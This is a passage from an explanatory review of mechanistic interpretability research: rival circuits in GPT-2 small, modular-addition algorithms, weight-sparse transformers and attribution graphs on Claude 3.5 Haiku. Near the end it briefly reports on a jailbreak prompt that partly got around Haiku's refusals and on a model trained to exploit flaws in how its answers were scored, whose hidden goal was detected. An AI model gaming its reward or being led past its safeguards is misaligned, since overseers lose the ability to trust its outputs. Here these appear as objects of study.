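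Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the causal tests for matching the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. More careful searching can't remove this ambiguity, because all the candidates meet the criteria.

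In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. After finding one circuit for the name task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the model's total. Each picked the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the two circuits' combined connections. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had 11 connections in common.

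Chen and colleagues also give a proof that such rivals can exist. They assume that each connection makes a roughly fixed contribution to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' contributions. Suppose a circuit keeps s of E connections, no connection changes any logit by more than B, and researchers measure D logits across all their prompts. Every circuit's total effect then lies in a D-dimensional box, which they divide into cells of width δ. Two circuits must share a cell if there are more circuits than cells:

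C(E, s) > (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s connections from E, and 2sB/δ is rounded up. The two circuits' summed effects on any logit then differ by at most δ. If the model prefers its answers by a large enough margin, so small a difference cannot change them. With enough circuits per cell, at least one pair must also have few connections in common.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. The proof counts one connection per head or MLP, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶, or about 10⁴⁷, circuits. Fifty prompts with one measured number each and ten cells per number give 10⁵⁰ cells, which is already more than the number of circuits. The counting argument also shows only that the two circuits match each other; it is a separate assumption that they match the full model. The proof makes rival circuits unsurprising in a network with many more connections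 than the task constrains, but the evidence for them in GPT-2 small comes from the experiments.

Those experiments show that many small subnetworks can do the task, but not that the model uses all of them. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. The second circuit therefore can't be an independent mechanism that works alongside the first, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

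The smallest circuit they found is also doubtful as an explanation. It has three connections, from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7 and on to the output, and is right 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the right answer in the full model. The circuit leaves out the inputs that direct this head's attention, so the head probably attends to all positions about equally. Since "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, it then lowers the logit of "John" more, which favors the right answer, "Mary".

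Stricter criteria can exclude some rivals. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three of them into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given input.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
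- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit significantly changes its performance.

A circuit fails the equivalence test if it outperforms the model, as happened when both names were repeated. A circuit would fail the independence test if the model contained a second complete mechanism, because the second would keep working after the first was removed. Makou and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary.

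### One mechanism at a different grain

Several circuits might still be one mechanism described at different levels of detail. Two diagrams with different connections can both show the model detecting a repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name. The results of Makou and colleagues support this view for copying, since their circuits were interchangeable. Tigges and colleagues also support it, since they found that the steps stayed the same when the heads performing them changed.

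The support is weaker for Chen and colleagues' two circuits. Their components overlap by 64%, far more than their connections do, but random sets of the same size would overlap by about 54%, because each circuit contains around 70% of all the components.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues showed in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that many automated methods add up a connection's effects across all token positions, so positive and negative effects can cancel. For the name task in GPT-2 small, adding up effects this way changed 17% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, compared with 4% from changing only the sample of sentences. The original circuit specified positions, but the circuits of Chen and colleagues and of Rai and colleagues do not, which may explain some of the disagreement between them.

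Any two circuits that give the same answers are the same mechanism if they are described coarsely enough, so saying that rival circuits share a mechanism can be empty. The claim is useful only if the shared description predicts something beyond those answers, such as what the model does after an ablation or which mistakes it makes. Chen and colleagues tested their circuits only on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right, so none of the rivals has been tested on the model's mistakes.

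## 2023–2025: examples from models built to be readable

GPT-2 small was trained to predict many kinds of text, so researchers who study how it predicts a name must separate that mechanism from everything else the model does. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training a different model, either a very small network on one task or a language model constrained to have few connections.

### Addition as rotation

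Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to answer new pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

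The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It does this for several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

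3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from all the frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The same steps can be worked through with smaller numbers on a clock face, which works modulo 12. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 3 means adding angles of 300 and 90 degrees. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is 1 on the clock.

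The answer 1 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, which is close. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so the answer 1 still scores 1, but 0 and 2 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from the two frequencies, the right answer totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1. Modulo 113, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998 with a single frequency, so using several frequencies matters even more.

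### A formula for every output

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by looking for waves in the weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six are prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network use five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the MLP to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, for instance, the MLP's activations contain

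44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is nearly a multiple of the identity for cos(w(a + b)). The matching formula explains between 93% and 98% of the variance along each of the ten directions.

Five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explain 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits the network can produce. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this formula, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing the ten directions in the MLP raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

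They also used the formula to study how the network learned. Restricted loss, which keeps only the key frequencies, measures how well the new algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies to measure how well the network can still do on its training pairs from memory.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already building the circuit while its accuracy on new pairs remained poor. Accuracy then improved suddenly as weight decay, which favours smaller weights, removed the rest of the memorised solution. An abrupt change in performance can therefore follow a gradual change inside the network. But these measures require knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the improvement would come.

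Researchers can check Nanda and colleagues' explanation of a network trained on modular addition against every possible input, which they cannot do for the three earlier examples. The explanation still has gaps at the level of neurons. A wave of one frequency, including its squares and products, accounts for more than 85% of the variance in only 433 of the 512 neurons. The trigonometric identities in the explanation also require multiplication, which a ReLU neuron cannot do directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present but did not fully explain how the neurons compute them.

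### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at the same value everywhere. The networks with fixed attention still placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

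All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, like a pizza. On the clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. Their midpoints are on the same line but on opposite sides of the centre, at distances of 0.97 and 0.26. The network has to treat the two sides alike, which it can do with absolute values. These are easy for ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). And because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, absolute values also let the network double the angle of the midpoint. The resulting score is approximately

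|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

In the clock algorithm, the right answer always scores 1 at each frequency. In the pizza algorithm, it scores 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. It scores 0 for 1 + 7, because those numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

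The formulas predict that the distance between a and b should affect the correct answer's logit in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score that is near 0 when distance explains most of the logit's variation and near 1 when it explains little. Their main pizza network scored 0.17 and their main clock network 0.85. As they gradually mixed ordinary attention into the fixed kind, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched.

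Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and under 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Even a perfect explanation of one network would not have shown this variation.

### One solution or several

These results cast doubt on the universality claim in "Zoom In". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had just tested whether networks converge on one method by extending the clock algorithm to other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as ways of reordering a list. Stander and colleagues then found a different kind of circuit in networks that had learned, under the same conditions, to combine reorderings.

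McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these circuits follow one template, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. In the theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs.

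In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined all the neurons of one frequency together, just before the ReLU step. In both networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a clock and the other as a pizza, the inputs formed a filled disc, as they should if the network adds the two positions. The group concludes that the clock, in which attention puts the summed angle on the rim of a circle, does not occur naturally. This also suggests that the neurons receive sums of waves and the ReLU step then creates the products.

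The difference in the outputs still needs explaining. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks that add modulo 31 and score at least 0.976 on the distance measure, so the distance between a and b hardly affects their answers. Networks may therefore share a first step and differ in what they do next. The same paper shows that a formula's good fit can be weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses, because each algorithm's formula explains 81% of the variance in the other's logits.

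The 2025 work restores universality in a weaker form than Olah and colleagues proposed, because networks can share a template but have different weights and output patterns. McCracken and colleagues offer only a conjecture for groups in general.

Modular addition has nonetheless served as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, a solved problem that helps researchers solve similar ones. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use every frequency, with no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the sparse waves known from modular addition appear. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric identities used for modular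 addition in an image generator as well.

The example lacks almost everything that makes a language model hard to study. The network does one task with a known mathematical structure, and a single circuit performs all of it. Students who work through the example don't practise choosing contrast sentences or separating one behaviour from thousands of others.

### A language model with few connections

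In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed how they trained language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (individual entries of the residual stream), so the model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many channels.

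Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could keep the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. It fixed every other node at its average activation (mean ablation). Each node is a single neuron or channel, much smaller than the attention heads in the indirect object identification circuit, and each connection is a single weight.

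In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP produces two signals. The detector signal is positive for both single and double marks. The type signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector signal as its key. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
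3. The head copies the type signal to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and performs the task almost perfectly. Its main components have 41 connections in all, including those outside the circuit, so a reader could plausibly trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Researchers took about a day to work out each of the three circuits they studied closely, compared with months for the curve detectors.

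The task is narrow, however, because the prompts differ only in the opening mark. The circuit therefore explains which mark the model outputs but not how the model determines that the string should end. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that one weight in this circuit also keeps the model from closing a string too early.

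### Mistakes that the circuit predicts

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two.

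The sparse model did have trouble with long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the sparse model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. The long-list test is better than the one Wang and colleagues made with repeated names, because someone who knew only that the model counts brackets would have had no reason to expect the trouble. But the bracket diagram is less complete than the one for quotation marks, because it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

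### What sparsity costs

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no restriction on its weights) with the same loss on ordinary code. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. If the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improve this trade-off. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a problem in late 2026.

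Since nobody is likely to build a leading model this way, Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal that marks a quotation mark as single or double, then used the bridges to transfer the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model responds to the translated signal, but not that it normally uses the same circuit.

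### Small circuits that mislead

Drori repeated the work on simple English stories and found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori then tested whether the search finds what the model really does. In a nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", required a circuit of about 10 nodes.

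Drori also used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

Drori blames the circuit search rather than sparse training. The experiments used zero ablation, and Drori thinks the original study's mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is also better supported than a circuit that is merely small and scores well, because the full model made the mistakes that the circuit predicted.

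Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered most of the lost performance on new text and restoring the weight everywhere else did not. About 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so some weights may have a role that no such rule can express. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

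Other researchers have tried to get sparse connections without training a sparse model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W of an ordinary model as a product AB of two mostly zero matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections, which researchers can ablate separately. The method gave circuits with fewer connections than rival methods did on tasks that included name-picking, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in that largest model, and replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, where they had to retrain the nonzero values to keep the errors from building up.

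## 2025: tracing features through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gao and colleagues made a language model easier to read by restricting how it was trained, but their method takes too much compute to use for a leading model. A group at Anthropic that included Chris Olah left an existing model unchanged and trained a more readable substitute for part of it. They published two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and measures its accuracy, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024.

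The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced one another and the model's output on a single prompt. Researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing those features in the real model.

### A stand-in for the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present in a layer, but not how an MLP computes new features from old ones. A transcoder imitates that computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits.

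Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The feature activations in layer l are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

where xₗ is the residual stream, Eₗ is a trained encoder matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up the contributions from this layer and all earlier ones:

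ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix D. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Writing to several layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. It cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

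The shorter path may not be the one the model takes. In the same example, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this exchange. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties can reward it for doing so. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. A short path in one of these graphs is therefore weak evidence that the model takes few steps.

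### How closely the stand-in matches

Ameisen and colleagues reported these figures for their largest transcoders:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The researchers also replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder and ran the resulting model on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder has almost twice the reconstruction error.

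A substitute that disagrees with the model this often can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

- The transcoder's features take the place of the MLPs.
- The attention patterns, and the numbers by which layer normalisation divides, stay fixed at the values they had when the original model read the prompt.
- At every layer and token position, an error term adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

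The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because error terms correct the differences. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge elsewhere. A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and see whether they respond alike. In the 18-layer model, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes.

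### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and

w(s→t) = Σₗ eₜᵀ Jₗ dₛ,ₗ

Here dₛ,ₗ is the vector that the source writes to layer l, and eₜ is the vector that the target uses to read the residual stream. Jₗ carries the written vector to the target's layer and position, directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. Because the attention patterns and normalisation are fixed, Jₗ is a constant matrix and the effects add.

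Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 3. It writes the vector (1, 0) in one layer and (0.5, 1) in the next, for a total of (1.5, 1). A later attention head at the final token puts 40% of its attention on "Digital" and, for simplicity, copies the vector unchanged, so it delivers (0.6, 0.4). If the target reads with the vector (2, −1), then w is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the edge weight is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the target's other inputs add up to 0.6, its total is 3.0, and it becomes active if its threshold is lower.

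Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the interactive version of *Circuit Tracing*, one feature that promotes "DA" gets its strongest input from a "Digital" feature (0.098), followed by an "Analytics" feature (0.083) and an error term (0.071). The error term cannot be interpreted, so the explanation of this feature is sensible but incomplete.

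### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, a program makes all the weights positive and scales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose feature A supplies 10% of the output's direct input and 50% of feature B's input, and feature B supplies 40% of the output's direct input. Feature A's influence on the output is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

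By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then removes the weakest edges between them. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary. In a graph for another acronym, raising the threshold from the default to 95% increased the number of remaining nodes from 55 to 236.

Researchers then label the remaining features from the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their connections. They group related features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt it matters only that the word begins with D. Grouping is necessary because the transcoder divides concepts very finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active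 on all twelve.

A person's judgement therefore determines what the final diagram contains. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful results from using language models to label and group features, although the procedure does not use the features' positions or connections.

### Testing a graph on the real model

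To test a graph, researchers return to the original model and multiply the activations of one group of features by a chosen number. Multiplying by −1, for instance, reverses the group's contribution. The researchers calculate how this changes the MLP outputs up to a certain layer, hold those outputs at the new values, and run the later layers with them. They can also inject features that were not active on the prompt.

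In this test, if the graph contains a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A with the attention patterns fixed will almost always weaken B, because the edge weight came from the same calculation. The informative results are the indirect effects, such as changes in a third feature that depends on B and in the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues consider the change in the answer the most important evidence. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results.

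Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but a poorer guide to how strongly. Researchers often had to push features to several times their normal strength, or to negative values, to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

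### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. It could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state and then its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the graph. In the first, features for "Dallas" activate a group of features related to Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups raise the probability of "Austin". The second, weaker route runs directly from "Dallas" to features that promote "Austin".

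When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model gave other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it gave words that were still related to Texas but were not capitals.

They then suppressed the Texas features and injected features from similar prompts about other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the new top answers:

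| Features injected | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are hard to explain as mere damage to the model, because each swap produced the one answer the diagram predicts. Swaps to places outside the United States had to be stronger, which suggests that the later steps work less readily with provinces, countries and empires than with states. The swaps show that the model can use an intermediate place to find a capital, but they do not measure how much of the original 98% depended on that step and how much on the shortcut.

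### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features on the line break, before the second line had begun, whereas the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only at the end of that line. The sound of "it" activated features for rhyming words, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

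The researchers first fixed the line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and changed only the features at the line break. Normally the model ended the line with "rabbit" 81% of the time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended it with "habit" 95% of the time. When they replaced the rhyme features with ones for an "ee" sound, its most likely ending was "chimpanzee".

A plan should also affect the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the model wrote the line, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed both planned words, injected "green" and sampled the whole line 500 times, 73% of the lines ended in "green", with wording that led up to it. In a separate test, they steered towards "green" at one token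 at a time, and it worked only at the line break. This makes it unlikely that the injected features simply make "green" more probable wherever they are injected.

To test whether the effect was limited to one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, although one line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Most of the published examples don't rhyme, so the injected features could override the rhyme. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

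The 70% figure measures how often an artificially strong plan controls the line, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. The suppression experiments are better evidence of what the model normally does, because they remove features it had activated on its own.

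### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers could check their labels thoroughly on addition. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, so the plots describe the features completely on this task.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found two main routes. One calculates the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other route estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to one for a sum near 92. Together, the two routes give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

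The combination features act like entries in a memorised addition table, and a short argument shows why the model needs a step like this. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Let f(a) and g(b) be what the two numbers contribute. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

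If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum in one step from the separate numbers.

Suppressing the features for either final digit disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into matches like the first.

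The same features work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item was the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, the sum of 1959 and 36. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. When they asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph contained no sign of that method.

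The plots also revealed mistakes in the labels. Using only ordinary text examples, the researchers had mislabeled the feature for 6 plus 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They point out that such errors must be more common for features such as those involved in refusals, because nobody can list every possible input. The labels in the other case studies had no comparable check.

### Names the model knows

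Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues investigated why Haiku responds differently to the two names.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default. They receive direct input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant, and more from features for unfamiliar names. A known name activates "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, so the model answers. An ordinary attribution graph for the prompt about Michael Jordan would not have revealed this, because it includes only active features and the suppressed ones are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing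 that prompt with one about an unfamiliar name.

When asked about Batkin, the model normally begins a refusal with 99.7% probability. Strengthening the "known answer" features lowered this to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely answer (51%). For Jordan, strengthening the "can't answer" features made a refusal (54%) more likely than "Basketball" (34%). Contrary to one prediction, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, even at strengths just short of breaking it. The required strengths were also very high, up to 20 times a reference activation, so the diagram probably leaves out much of the mechanism.

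The circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name but had not learned any of his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This single case doesn't show how often false answers have this cause.

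### The other case studies

Lindsey and colleagues describe six more cases:

- **Languages:** Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese largely through shared features, and separate features select the language of the answer.
- **Diagnosis:** Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, it activates features for preeclampsia, a condition the prompt does not name, and these influence which symptom it suggests asking about.
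- **Harmful requests:** General features for harmful requests draw on features for many specific kinds of harm, and fine-tuning probably created these connections.
- **A jailbreak:** The researchers traced why one prompt designed to get around the model's refusals partly succeeded.
- **Written reasoning:** On one problem the model performs the calculation it describes, while on another it works backwards from an answer that the user suggested.
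- **A hidden goal:** In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, a feature for those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations.

### Where the graphs fail

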